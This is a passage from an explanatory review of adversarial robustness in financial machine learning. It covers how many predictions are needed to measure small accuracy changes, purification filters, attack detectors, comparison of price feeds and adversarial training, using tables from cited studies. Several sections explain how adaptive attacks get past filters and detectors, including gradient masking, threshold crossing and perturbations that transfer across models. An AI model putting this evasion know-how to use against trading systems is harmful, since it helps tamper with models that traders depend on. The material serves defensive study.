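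Parallel hardware can process many copies at once, which shortens the wait but costs money. Nehemya and colleagues warn that the extra computation a complex detector needs could make a high-frequency system useless, and that some traders might prefer to risk the attack. They give no timings, so it is unclear how much extra computation would be too much.

A model that trades once a day has time for even 100,000 calls, which would take under two minutes. Adversarial training avoids the delay in fast markets too, because the extra computation happens before the model goes live. Training with ten PGD steps per update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, and a firm that retrains every few weeks repeats that work each time.

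### Ten years of data for two percentage points

With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. An image researcher can see at once whether a defence has cost two points. For a market model that is right about half the time, the standard error after n independent predictions is √(0.25/n). Setting two standard errors equal to an advantage d over guessing gives

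n = 1/d²

| Accuracy to tell from 50% | Independent predictions needed | Years of daily data for one share |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 400 | 1.6 |
| 52% | 2,500 | 10 |
| 51% | 10,000 | 40 |

Even this is optimistic, because a model that is truly right 52% of the time will score above 52% in only about half of such tests. To pass the two-standard-error threshold in four tests out of five, it needs about 4,900 predictions, or 19 years of them, and few people would assume that the market stayed the same for that long.

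Adding more data from the same period helps less than it seems to. Shares tend to rise and fall together, so 100 shares on one day do not provide 100 independent predictions. Overlapping windows have the same problem, as Goldblum and colleagues showed in their order-book experiments.

Comparing two defences on the same days is somewhat easier, because only the days when they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If they disagree on a fifth of days, a two-percentage-point difference takes about 2,000 days to reach two standard errors. If they disagree on half, it takes about 5,000.

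Large effects can be detected with few samples. If an attack flips 40 of 100 predictions, the estimated flip rate is 40% with a standard error of about 5 points, and it can be measured before the true labels are known. A few hundred windows are therefore enough to show that an attack works or that a defence blocks it, but not that the defended model can still predict anything.

### Accuracy, flipped predictions and trading losses

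The three obvious measures of damage can rank different defences as best. Suppose three defended models each predict correctly on 520 of 1,000 days before an attack, and a trader stakes the same sum every day. If the attack turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, the trader loses twice the day's price move, because a gain becomes a loss. If it corrects a wrong prediction, the trader gains the same amount. The numbers in the table are invented.

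| | Defence A | Defence B | Defence C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions made wrong | 150 | 35 | 120 |
| Average price move on those days | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Wrong predictions made correct | 150 | 5 | 80 |
| Average price move on those days | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Predictions flipped | 300 | **40** | 200 |
| Accuracy under attack | **52%** | 49% | 48% |
| Profit lost, as a share of one day's stake | 150% | 120% | **16%** |

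A is the most accurate because its errors and lucky corrections cancel out, even though the attacker controls nearly a third of its predictions. B is the most stable but fails on days with large moves. C is the least accurate but loses the least money.

No single measure is enough. A model that always outputs "up" never flips, so counting flips alone would give a useless model a perfect score. Traders care about profit, but a handful of extreme days can determine it, so it is even noisier than accuracy. Reporting flips alongside clean accuracy would show how much control the attacker has and how much accuracy the defence loses, while trading loss would show whether the flips happen on days that matter. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) similarly evaluates credit-type models on expected loss and the size of the worst losses, in addition to the usual accuracy scores.

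Even two statistical scores can move in opposite directions under the same perturbation. When Wu and colleagues added orders to the sell side of the order book, their linear model's accuracy fell from 53.0% to 49.8%, but its F-score, averaged equally over the three labels, rose from 38.5% to 42.5%.

### Gold prices drawn as pictures

*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (Ma, 2026) illustrates several of these difficulties. The paper uses daily gold prices from the Shanghai Gold Exchange from 2005 to 2025 and draws each 15-day window as two greyscale images, one a chart of prices and volumes and the other a grid of 15 technical indicators over the 15 days. The networks had to predict whether the price would rise or fall the next day.

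On the full data, the classifiers could not predict whether the price would rise or fall the next day. Their average Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) was −0.002, where 0 means no relation to the truth, and there is little point in testing the robustness of a model that has learned nothing. Ma attributes the failure to days when the price barely moved, since a rise of 0.01% and a fall of 0.01% get opposite labels despite being almost the same. The main experiments therefore drop every window whose next-day return was smaller than 0.6% in either direction, which raises the average MCC to 0.082.

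As Ma stresses, the filter can't be used in live trading, because a trader doesn't know today whether tomorrow's move will exceed 0.6%. The filter also makes the task easier, because the networks only have to predict the direction of moves already known to exceed that threshold.

Only 41% of the days pass the filter. The best-known figure from the attack tests, a clean MCC of 0.121, corresponds to an accuracy of about 56% if both labels are equally common. If the same network did no better than chance on the other 59% of days, its overall accuracy would be about 52.5%. But the filter keeps the days on which most money changes hands, so the easier prediction task still has some value.

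It also shrinks the test set from 699 days to 279. The standard error of an MCC near zero is about 1/√279, or 0.06, so 0.121 is barely two standard errors above zero. Ma reports a smaller variation between eight training runs, but every run used the same 279 days, so that variation doesn't include the sampling error from the small test set.

The attack was PGD with access to the true label. The perturbation budgets went up to 1/255 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, which is one step on the usual scale of 256 grey levels. The two-branch networks process the images separately before combining them.

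| Network | Image attacked | MCC, no attack | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, chart only | Chart | 0.109 | 0.054 | −0.088 |
| Small, indicators only | Indicators | 0.079 | 0.024 | −0.186 |
| Small, two branches | Indicators | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| Small, two branches | Both | 0.121 | 0.071 | −0.072 |
| ResNet-18, chart only | Chart | 0.019 | −0.443 | −0.952 |
| ResNet-18, indicators only | Indicators | 0.082 | −0.999 | −1.000 |
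| ResNet-18, two branches | Both | 0.095 | −0.983 | −1.000 |

The MCC of ResNet-18, a larger network pretrained on ordinary photographs, could reach −1 only because the attack used the true labels. Without them, flipping every prediction of the indicator network would change its MCC from 0.082 to −0.082. The −1 does show that a change of a quarter of a grey level was enough to flip practically every correct prediction.

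These pixel changes are unlikely to be a practical threat to a trader. The stored images use whole-number grey levels, so saving the image would round away a change of 0.25/255. An attacker would have to alter the pixel values inside the software after it had loaded the image. Ma calls the attack a stress test of the image representation and does not claim that a real adversary would work this way.

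A small change in price does not necessarily produce a small change in pixels. The price part of the chart is 192 pixels tall, so if the window spans a 5% price range, each row covers about 0.026%. A much smaller change in price may leave the drawing unchanged. A slightly larger one can move the end of a bar by a row, which turns some pixels from black to a visible shade and exceeds the budget of 1/255 many times over. The indicator image has 225 values, each enlarged to a block of roughly 290 pixels. PGD can change each pixel in a block separately, but a false price can only change the whole block.

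The most encouraging result in the table, the two-branch network's MCC of 0.084, depends on the attacker altering the indicator image but not the chart image. Both images come from the same prices, so someone who falsified the price feed would usually change both. When PGD changed both, the network's MCC fell to −0.072.

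## Can filtering or detection remove tampered inputs?

Filters remove only some kinds of tampering, and a filter strong enough to stop an attack on returns may also remove most of the signal. Detectors have mostly done badly on market data, and even a fairly accurate one would raise mostly false alarms if attacks were rare. Comparing prices from independent sources is more promising, but it helps only against a falsified feed.

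A filter (or purifier) alters every input before it reaches the model, to try to remove any perturbation. A detector leaves inputs unchanged and rejects any that look suspicious. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection* (2024) notes that an advantage of purification is that it does not require retraining the model. None of the studies of attacks on financial series and transaction records that Zeng and colleagues review includes an effective defence of either kind. Much of the evidence therefore comes from other fields.

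### Averaging the returns

The simplest filter replaces each return with the mean of itself and the four before it:

yₜ = (rₜ + rₜ₋₁ + rₜ₋₂ + rₜ₋₃ + rₜ₋₄) / 5

If an attacker alternately raises and lowers the returns by ε, any five-day average moves by only ε/5, because four of the five changes cancel in pairs. But if the attacker raises every return by ε, the average rises by the full ε. Slow waves also mostly get through. A wave that repeats every 20 days keeps about 90% of its height.

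The filter also shrinks the ordinary noise. If returns are independent, the standard deviation of the average is 1/√5, or about 45%, of a single return's. Relative to the noise, a constant shift is therefore more than twice as large after filtering as before.

A constant shift in returns makes the price drift, while alternating changes barely show on a price chart. A check on price levels is therefore most likely to catch the changes that the filter lets through, so the two work better together than either does alone.

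The average also lags, because the five returns in it are on average two steps old. That is two days in daily data and about 0.4 seconds in the order-book data behind *DeepLOB*. A centred average, which uses two returns before the current one and two after, removes the lag but needs returns that don't exist yet.

This is a trap for anyone who filters a whole price history before running a backtest (a trial of a strategy on past data). If prices follow a random walk, nobody can predict the next return. But the centred average already contains the next return, and the correlation between them is 1/√5. A rule that follows the sign of the centred average would appear to be right

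1/2 + arcsin(1/√5)/π ≈ 65%

of the time. Any filter that processes the full series at once can leak the future in the same way, and a researcher might conclude that it had improved both robustness and accuracy.

Even an honest filter can remove the signal. Suppose each day's return tends slightly to reverse the last one, with a correlation of −0.1. A model that uses the latest return predicts the next direction correctly 53.2% of the time. If it receives only the latest five-day average, that drops to 51.4%. A model that receives the whole series of averages can recover some of the loss, because

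yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = (rₜ − rₜ₋₅) / 5

and this difference contains the latest return again. Unfortunately, it also contains the attacker's alternating changes.

### Removing small movements

Wavelet thresholding is meant to keep large jumps sharp while removing small wiggles. It splits a series into averages and differences at several time scales, deletes the small differences, and rebuilds the series. The example below applies the simplest version, which uses Haar wavelets, to the four daily returns from the earlier logistic-regression example (0.40, −0.30, 0.20 and 0.50).

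1. Replace each pair with its average and half the difference between its members. The first pair becomes 0.05 and 0.35, and the other becomes 0.35 and −0.15.
2. Do the same with the two averages, 0.05 and 0.35. They become 0.20 and −0.15.
3. Set every half-difference smaller than a threshold to zero. With a threshold of 0.18, only the 0.35 survives.
4. Reverse the first two steps to rebuild the series, which is now 0.55, −0.15, 0.20 and 0.20.

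Without a filter, FGSM changed the prediction for these returns from "up" to "down". With the filter, the clean returns score 0.125 and the attacked returns score 0.0875. The prediction stays "up", and the filter appears to have stopped the attack.

Thresholding suits heartbeat signals because the pulses are much larger than the noise around them. In the illustrative model of weak signals, each feature shifts by 0.0126, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Almost every large movement is noise, so no threshold can separate signal from noise by size.

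### Rebuilding the window

Other filters rebuild the whole window with a neural network. *Purify++* (2023) lists denoising autoencoders, compression-and-recovery models and diffusion models among the purifiers researchers have tried on images.

An autoencoder compresses its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Training on clean data minimises the squared difference between input and output. The narrow layer can't carry everything, so the network learns to keep the common patterns and, ideally, drops the perturbation. But it may also drop a faint signal, because losing it barely increases the error. In the weak-signal model, the signal makes up only 0.0126², or about 0.016%, of each feature's mean square.

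A diffusion purifier first adds enough random noise to the input to mask the perturbation. A network trained to remove noise added to clean examples then removes this noise in many small steps, leaving a sample that should resemble clean data. *NADD* (2026) explains that more noise removes more of the attack, but the rebuilt sample may then belong to a different class. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that, above a certain amount of noise, the rebuilt image looked quite different from the original.

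In a photograph, the outline of a cat is much stronger than the perturbation, so a defender can add enough noise to hide the perturbation without losing the cat. No amount of noise does this in the weak-signal model. Suppose the added noise has a standard deviation s times that of the noise already in each feature, and the denoiser is ideal. The rebuilt total then keeps a fraction 1/(1 + s²) of both the signal and the attacker's push, and fresh noise replaces the rest. In the table, the attacker raises all 100 features by 0.1.

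| Added noise (s) | Fraction kept | Clean accuracy | "Up" predictions under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 55.0% | 83.9% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 54.0% | 78.7% |
| 1 | 50% | 52.5% | 69.1% |
| 3 | 10% | 50.5% | 54.0% |

By the time the attacker has lost control, the model is guessing.

Diffusion purification can also be too slow. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced a widely known version called DiffPure, says the method can't be used for real-time tasks because it takes longer as the amount of noise increases. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues mention a later diffusion purifier, used in classifying power system events, that accounts for real-time limits. The delay could be acceptable for a model that trades once a day.

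### When the attacker knows about the filter

The wavelet filter blocked an attack computed on the model alone. An adaptive attacker computes the perturbation on the filter and the model together. In every row of the table, no return changes by more than 0.05.

| Attack | Returns before the filter | Returns after the filter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40, −0.30, 0.20, 0.50 | 0.55, −0.15, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.125 (up) |
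| Gradient of the model alone | 0.35, −0.35, 0.25, 0.45 | 0.525, −0.175, 0.175, 0.175 | 0.0875 (up) |
| Gradient through filter and model | 0.35, −0.35, 0.15, 0.45 | 0.50, −0.20, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.05 (up) |
| Crossing the threshold | 0.35, −0.35, 0.25, 0.55 | 0.35, −0.35, 0.40, 0.40 | −0.175 (down) |

The last attack widens the gap between the two pair averages from 0.30 to 0.40. Half of that is 0.20, above the threshold of 0.18, so the filter now keeps a difference that it used to delete, and the score drops by 0.30. The gradient doesn't reveal this because small changes to a deleted difference don't affect the score. This is called gradient masking, and it would lead a researcher who tested the filter only with gradient attacks to wrongly report that the prediction was stable at this budget.

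The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways a defence can hide the gradient. It can include a step with no usable gradient, such as thresholding. It can add randomness, as a diffusion purifier does. It can also run through so many repeated computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes, which is a risk in the purifier's long chain of denoising steps.

In principle, none of these defences stops a determined attacker. The attacker can replace a hard-to-differentiate step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, or average the gradient over many random draws. Using techniques matched to the three cases, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) circumvented seven of nine defences accepted that year at the ICLR machine-learning conference. Carlini and Wagner had already done something similar for detectors in a 2017 paper subtitled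 "Bypassing Ten Detection Methods".

Some defences hold up better. The DiffPure paper introduces a way to compute gradients through the entire purifier, and reports that DiffPure was still more robust on images than earlier methods when attacked with those gradients. A trading firm can also keep its filter secret, whereas researchers testing a published image defence have to assume the attacker knows how it works. But traders use a few standard filters, so an attacker may be able to guess which one a firm has chosen.

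### Can a better description of the data help?

Many traders already transform their data for reasons unrelated to security. Alemany and Pissinou (2020), in *The Dilemma Between Data Transformations and Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether common transformations make a classifier harder to fool. They used a recurrent network to distinguish 12 activities from recordings of one person's body motion and vital signs. The attacker had full access to the network.

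Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the 22 original features with a smaller number of combinations that account for most of the variation. Two other methods drop some of the features. Candlesticks reduce a stretch of 20 readings to its opening, highest, lowest and closing values. An exponential moving average (EMA) is a running mean that gives recent readings more weight. The table shows the perturbation budget at which 30% of attacks succeeded, and the change in robustness relative to the untransformed data at a budget of 0.80.

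| Transformation | Clean accuracy | Budget for 30% success | Change in robustness at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.93% | 0.51 | n/a |
| PCA, 50% of components | 96.71% | 0.40 | +24.39% |
| PCA, 81% of components | 98.80% | 0.76 | −43.90% |
| PCA, 27% of components | 95.00% | 0.34 | −60.98% |
| Features chosen by random forest | 96.11% | 0.13 | −31.71% |
| Low-variance features dropped | 91.32% | 0.15 | −65.85% |
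| Candlesticks | 92.78% | 0.11 | −60.98% |
| EMA | 96.48% | 0.51 | −7.32% |

Alemany and Pissinou conclude that PCA helps if it keeps about as many dimensions as the data really have, which they estimate at 9 to 11. Their two measures of robustness give conflicting results. With half the components, the model was more robust at the large budget than it was without PCA, but attacks needed a smaller budget to reach 30% success. With 81% of the components, both results were reversed. They also cite Carlini and Wagner's finding that PCA made a fully connected network more robust but not a convolutional one.

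The results are more consistent for candlesticks and moving averages, which both matter to traders. Candlesticks made the network much easier to fool, while the moving average made almost no difference. However, the attack seems to have altered the network's inputs after the transformation, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how well smoothing removes changes to the raw readings. Financial data might also behave differently because it has far less signal.

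How an order book is encoded can matter much more. Tiny orders can scramble the usual list of price levels. In their Helsinki test, Wu and colleagues tried two replacements for it. The first records how many shares are waiting at each price in a fixed window around the mid-price. In the second, each entry is the running total of shares from the best price outwards. The table shows accuracy before and after they added the tiny orders.

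| Model | Usual list | Fixed window | Running totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 53.0% → 49.4% | 59.6% → 59.6% | 54.2% → 54.2% |
| Plain neural network | 60.1% → 50.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% | 71.3% → 71.3% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 70.7% → 57.8% | 75.2% → 75.2% | 77.5% → 77.5% |

The new encodings leave the false orders in the data, but a small order changes the input only slightly. In the earlier example of four one-share orders, the running totals change by a combined 14 shares, compared with 4 for the fixed window, because each order also adds to every total farther out. Either change is trivial when the entries are in the hundreds or thousands of shares.

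This makes cheap attacks less effective, but an order for thousands of shares would still change the input by thousands. A fixed window also ignores orders outside it. The model that Goldblum and colleagues attacked used a size-weighted average price instead, and distant orders had the most influence on that average. Nobody yet knows how much an optimised attack on the new encodings would cost.

### Detecting an attack on market data

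Nehemya and colleagues gave their detectors unrealistic advantages. The defender knew the exact universal perturbation, the 120 windows used to compute it, and the share of windows under attack, and the attacker couldn't adapt. The researchers added the perturbation to 10% of those windows and trained two detectors, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a neural network, to recognise it. They tested both on six later weeks of data, again with 10% of the windows attacked.

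The nearest-neighbour detector failed to find the attacked windows. The neural network found more of them but raised so many false alarms that Nehemya and colleagues call it unreliable. Both detectors got worse over time, so a trader would have to retrain them every few weeks. The researchers suggest that a detector has to model the market's normal behaviour, the same difficult task the trading system has.

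However, 10% of 120 windows is only 12 attacked examples, and a detector with more training data might have done better. How much better depends on the shape of the perturbation. Suppose one-minute returns are independent and normal with a standard deviation σ, and the detector knows exactly how the perturbation changes the window's returns. Let Δr be the list of those changes. The best possible detection rate with 5% false alarms is

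Φ(‖Δr‖₂ / σ − 1.645)

where Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Take σ as 0.05% and consider two perturbations of 25 closing prices, both with an average size of about 0.02%. If the adjustments alternate between +0.02% and −0.02%, each return changes by 0.04% and the best detector finds 99% of attacked windows. If they climb steadily from −0.04% to +0.04%, each return changes by only 0.003% and the best detector finds about 9%. More training data can't improve on that. A steady climb also tilts the recent trend, which the networks in that experiment seem mostly to have copied.

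Luszczynski trained a four-layer convolutional network to separate real share prices from prices altered to steer a forecaster. Its accuracy was 52.08% on the attack that changes the forecast's endpoints and 56.25% on the one that changes its fitted line. The scores imply that half of the test inputs were altered, so guessing would score 50%. They also imply that, on the endpoint attack, the network was right on about 28% of one class and 76% of the other, so it strongly favoured one answer. These attacks used the 2% limit on daily changes, so the network did not reliably detect even fairly large changes.

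The same kind of detector was right 92.83% of the time on a different attack, in which a generative adversarial network (GAN) produced the false series. A GAN trains a generator against a critic that is trained to distinguish the generator's output from real data. The false returns had nearly the same standard deviation as the real ones (1.48% against 1.63%), but the generator had collapsed to a single pattern, a large rise followed by a steep fall. The detector's success reflects a poorly trained generator and doesn't show that the detector could catch a careful attacker.

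### Looking for specks in a picture

Detectors have done better on other kinds of series. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar (2023), in *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers*, turn each series into a recurrence plot, a square picture in which the pixel at row t and column u is

R(t, u) = |x(t) − x(u)|

An adversarial perturbation appears in the plot as small specks. Opening and closing, two standard image operations, suppress or enlarge these specks. The operations noticeably change the plot of an attacked series but barely change that of a clean one. The method evens out local contrast and summarises the original plot and its two altered versions with two numbers each. It then gives the six numbers to an outlier detector trained only on clean series.

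Across all 85 datasets of the UCR archive, this method ranked significantly above an earlier detector and random guessing. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar examined two datasets more closely and found that the six numbers also separated attacks from random noise of the same strength. Computing them was on average 3.65 times as fast as with the earlier detector, but slower for the longest series, because the picture's size grows with the square of the series' length.

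The paper reports ranks rather than detection and false-alarm rates, so a trader can't tell how often the detector would raise an alarm. The outlier detector is set to treat roughly 10% of the clean training series as outliers, which suggests frequent false alarms. At least half of the test series were under attack. The attacker didn't know about the detector, and the researchers left testing against an attacker who does for future work. Returns are also a problem because neighbouring returns differ almost at random, so even a clean recurrence plot of returns would be full of specks.

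An attacker can also alter fewer readings. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues found that their attack on electricity forecasters, which altered only selected time steps, was harder to detect than one that altered every step.

A detector may still be useful if it forces the attacker to make smaller changes. Anand and Pappas (2026) design a forecaster around this idea in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*. They treat the problem as a game in which the defender chooses the forecaster first and the attacker then does as much damage as possible within a detection budget. The alarm threshold serves as ε, so the defender only has to withstand attacks too small to trigger it.

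### A combined defence

*RobustFTS*, a 2026 workshop paper at ICLR, reports the best results for a defence of financial models. It combines three methods:

- It adds random noise to the input in proportion to recent volatility, so that a quiet share gets less noise than a jumpy one.
- It trains the models on perturbed inputs, but only on perturbations within realistic market limits.
- It runs several kinds of model on the same input and raises an alarm when they disagree, on the theory that an attack makes different architectures fail in different ways.

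With these defences, the "robust prediction rate" rose from 12.4% to 73.2%, while the forecasting error on clean data grew by only 2%. The detector found 89.4% of attacks with 5% false alarms. The tests covered six architectures and three families of attack, over horizons of up to a day.

The models in *RobustFTS* are forecasters, so these figures don't carry over to classifiers. The abstract doesn't define the robust prediction rate. A forecast almost always changes a little under attack, so the 73.2% depends on how large a change counts as a failure. A 2% larger error can also make a forecaster worse than the historical average. A forecaster with an R² of 0.4% has an error only 0.2% smaller than that of the average, so a 2% increase would more than erase its advantage.

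According to the abstract, adaptive attacks need further study. An attacker can average out the added random noise. The disagreement detector is vulnerable because perturbations transfer between models. When Nehemya and colleagues computed a perturbation on one network, it also made the other two output "up" on 93% to 95% of windows. If three networks each output "up" on 93% of attacked windows, all three must agree on at least 79% of them, and the detector would not flag those windows. A more varied set of models might disagree more often, but an attacker who knew the set could target all of them at once.

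*RobustFTS* also reports that two foundation models, Lag-Llama and TimeGPT, were 18 to 21 percentage points more vulnerable than models built for the task. That may not hold for foundation models in general. Zhang and colleagues found very large differences in vulnerability among the ones they attacked, though none of their data were financial.

### How many alarms would be real?

A detection rate of 89.4% with 5% false alarms sounds good, but its value depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 1 window in 1,000 is under attack. Of 100,000 windows, 100 are then attacked and 99,900 are clean. The detector flags about 89 of the attacked windows and 4,995 of the clean ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

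89.4 / (89.4 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%. At 5%, a model that makes a prediction every minute of a 390-minute trading day would produce about 20 false alarms per share per day, too many for anyone to investigate.

A trader could skip every flagged trade without investigating. This would avoid most of the attacked trades and lose about 5% of the clean ones, which may be worthwhile. But the clean windows most likely to be flagged are the unusual ones, and these may come just before the largest price moves, so skipping them could cost much more than 5% of the profit. An attacker who knew the rule could also trigger flags on purpose to keep the trader out of the market.

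Sustained attacks are easier to detect than brief ones. Across 20 non-overlapping windows, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about one alarm if every window were clean and about 18 if every window were under attack. Counting alarms over an afternoon could therefore reveal continuous tampering with a feed, but would miss tampering only before a few important trades.

### Comparing several feeds

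Nehemya and colleagues suggest that a trader could collect prices from several brokers and discard any that don't match. The trader then doesn't have to know what a normal market looks like, which is the hardest part of detection, because market moves appear in every feed and cancel when one feed is subtracted from another. With only two feeds, the trader can see a mismatch but can't tell which price is false. A trader with three independent feeds can use the median price, which someone who falsifies one feed can't push outside the range of the other two.

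The feeds have to be closely synchronised. If a share's one-minute moves have a standard deviation of 0.05%, its price typically moves by 0.0065% in one second and 0.02% in ten. A false change of 0.02% would stand out between two feeds that are one second apart, but not between feeds that are ten seconds apart. Nehemya and colleagues point out that brokers around the world send data at slightly different times, that high-frequency data contain innocent errors, and that paying several brokers may be too expensive for an individual. For daily closing prices, the delay hardly matters and the check is cheap.

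Comparing data feeds does not reveal tampering if the feeds share a falsified source, or if the attacker alters the data inside the trader's own software after the comparison. It also cannot detect attacks made through real orders, because those orders appear in every accurate feed.

Regulators wouldn't face the same time pressure. Nehemya and colleagues propose that regulators compare many brokers' records after the fact, either routinely or when trading programs behave strangely. That would come too late to prevent the victim's losses, but it could identify which broker's prices had been wrong.

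## Does adversarial training work on financial series?

Adversarial training is used in finance both to make models withstand attackers and to improve their predictions when nobody is attacking. Most of the published gains on market data are in prediction without an attacker, and they are small. In the most direct test of protection, retraining roughly halved an attacker's influence over a price classifier but also removed about half of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

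### Training for better predictions

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing Stock Movement Prediction with Adversarial Training*, believed they were the first to try the method on time series. They used it to discourage models from learning noise, not to defend against an attacker. They argue that a share's closing price is only one sample from the prices it could have had that day, so a model whose prediction depends on the exact figure has probably learned noise. Training on slightly altered copies of the data with the original labels should reduce that dependence.

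The network is an LSTM with an attention layer, which sets the weight given to each day. It takes up to 15 days of data, with 11 features per day, and condenses them into a vector e. The last layer computes the score ŷ = w·e + b, and the sign of the score is the prediction.

Feng and colleagues perturb e instead of the prices, for two reasons. Computing gradients back through every day is slow, and changes to different days might interact in ways they could not control. With y as +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall, and a loss of ℓ(y, ŷ) = max(0, 1 − yŷ), they minimise

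Σ ℓ(y, ŷ) + β·Σ ℓ(y, ŷ_adv) + (α/2)·‖Θ‖²

The first sum is the ordinary loss. The second is the loss after e moves a distance ε in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The last term penalises large weights anywhere in the network.

Because the last layer is linear, the effect of the perturbation can be worked out exactly. The gradient with respect to e is −y·w, so for any example with yŷ below 1,

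y·ŷ_adv = y·ŷ − ε‖w‖

The perturbation worsens the score by the same amount for every share and day. If every training example has yŷ below 1, the second sum equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the size of w. The scores that Feng and colleagues plot for unseen data run from about −0.6 to 0.6, so this condition may well hold in training too. The method would then be a kind of weight penalty. That makes its success a little puzzling, because Feng and colleagues also report that ordinary weight penalties did not help the same network generalise.

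#### How large was the gain?

They used two datasets of daily US share prices. ACL18 has 88 shares and a test period of October to December 2015, and KDD17 has 50 shares and a test period of 2016. In both, they kept only days when the price rose by at least 0.55% or fell by at least 0.5%. As with Ma's gold prices, a trader could not apply this filter in advance.

The table gives the accuracy and MCC on each dataset. StockNet is an earlier model also designed to account for the randomness of prices.

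| Model | ACL18 accuracy | ACL18 MCC | KDD17 accuracy | KDD17 MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StockNet | 54.96% | 0.017 | 51.93% | 0.034 |
| Attention LSTM | 54.90% | 0.104 | 51.94% | 0.026 |
| The same, with random noise | 55.08% | 0.110 | 52.43% | 0.041 |
| The same, with adversarial training | 57.20% | 0.148 | 53.05% | 0.052 |

The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 3.11% over StockNet, is relative. Adversarial training raised the LSTM's accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on ACL18 and 1.1 on KDD17. Gains of that size would be valuable, if real, for a model that starts at 52% to 55% accuracy.

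It is hard to tell whether the accuracy gains from adversarial training on the ACL18 dataset are real or due to chance. The test period covers 88 shares over 64 trading days, which gives at most 5,632 predictions before filtering. If these were independent, the standard error of the accuracy would be about 0.7 percentage points. But shares move together. If correct predictions for different shares on the same day had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would be about 2 points. Comparing two networks on the same days removes some of this error, though probably not all of it. Feng and colleagues averaged five training runs, which reduces the variation from random starting weights but not the error from testing on a single three-month period.

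The comparison with random noise also doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the perturbation adversarially, because the noise was added to the network's inputs and the adversarial perturbation to e. On ACL18, the noise-trained network's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, about the size of the accuracy gap between the two versions. The code is public, and running it on the years since 2016 would be a much better test than any reanalysis of the original figures.

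#### Why this is not a test of security

Feng and colleagues report that adversarial training made their network more robust. Under attack, the ordinary LSTM's relative drop in accuracy was 4.31 times that of the adversarially trained one. But the attack changed e, the network's internal representation of its input data. An attacker outside the firm can't change e directly and would have to change prices instead.

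A limit on changes to e does not restrict how far a change in price can move it. The lower layers could turn a tiny price change into a change in e many times larger than ε, and the loss does not penalize this. The loss may even encourage it, since a network can make a fixed ε matter less by spreading its vectors farther apart. Testing whether the model resists tampering would require attacking the prices themselves and recomputing the 11 features from them.

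#### Scaling the budget by time step

*ASAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021), from Peking University and the Japanese broker Mizuho Securities, was a second attempt to improve predictions. (These are not the Zhang and colleagues who attacked foundation models.) Its models forecast how many shares will trade in the next hour or the next five minutes. Volume is much easier to predict than returns. Averaging the volume in the same time slot over the previous 20 days correctly predicts whether volume will rise or fall from the last slot 71% of the time.

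They object to giving every input the same perturbation budget. Neighbouring pixels are roughly interchangeable, but the last five minutes of trading matter more than the same five minutes three weeks ago. So each input i gets its own scale αᵢ between 0 and 1, and with an L∞ limit the rule becomes

|δᵢ| ≤ αᵢ·ε

In one version, the scale shrinks steadily for older data. In the version that gives the method its name, adaptively scaled adversarial training, it depends on the input's value xᵢ and the gradient gᵢ of the loss:

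αᵢ ∝ |xᵢ| / |gᵢ|

The method rescales the result so that the largest αᵢ is 1. Large inputs get a larger αᵢ because they are likely to shift more between the training and test periods. Inputs with large gradients get a smaller αᵢ so that a few sensitive inputs don't dominate the training. The method also averages the loss over the clean input and each of the one to three attack steps, instead of using only the final, worst step.

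The data cover the stocks in Japan's Topix 500 index. The models were trained on data from 2017 and tested on data from January and February 2018. The table shows their mean squared error in forecasting log volume on clean data.

| Model | Hourly: ordinary | Hourly: standard adversarial | Hourly: ASAT | Five-minute: ordinary | Five-minute: standard adversarial | Five-minute: ASAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
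| Linear | 0.227 | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.808 | 0.677 | 0.671 |
| LSTM | 0.223 | 0.221 | 0.220 | 0.801 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Transformer | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.665 | 0.658 | 0.626 |

ASAT cut the Transformer's error by 8% on the hourly data and 6% on the five-minute data. For the linear model, any kind of adversarial training gave nearly all the benefit, and the LSTM hardly benefited. The 20-day average has an error of 0.249 on the hourly data and 0.700 on the five-minute data. The paper says that all three networks beat it, but on the five-minute data the LSTM never does, and the linear model does only after adversarial training.

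The baselines may have been unusually prone to overfitting. Zhang and colleagues split the 2017 data at random into training and development sets, and used the development set to choose which version of each model to keep. Windows from the same days could appear in both sets, so the development set was poorly suited to detecting a model that had memorised 2017. Splitting the data by date might have produced baselines that overfitted less, leaving less for adversarial training to correct.

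The robustness results for ASAT are favourable but not very informative. With a budget of 0.001, an L∞ attack raised the ordinary five-minute Transformer's error by 0.000068 and the ASAT version's by 0.000046. The ASAT increase was a third smaller, but the ordinary model's error started at 0.665, so the attack had made it only 0.01% worse. The figures also appear inconsistent. They show a larger average effect from altering one input than from altering all of them with supposedly the same budget, but the strongest attack on all the inputs can't do less damage than an attack on one. Either the two columns use different scales or the attack on all the inputs was weak. In further tests with larger budgets, the ASAT models were about as robust as the 20-day average.

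### Training against an attacker

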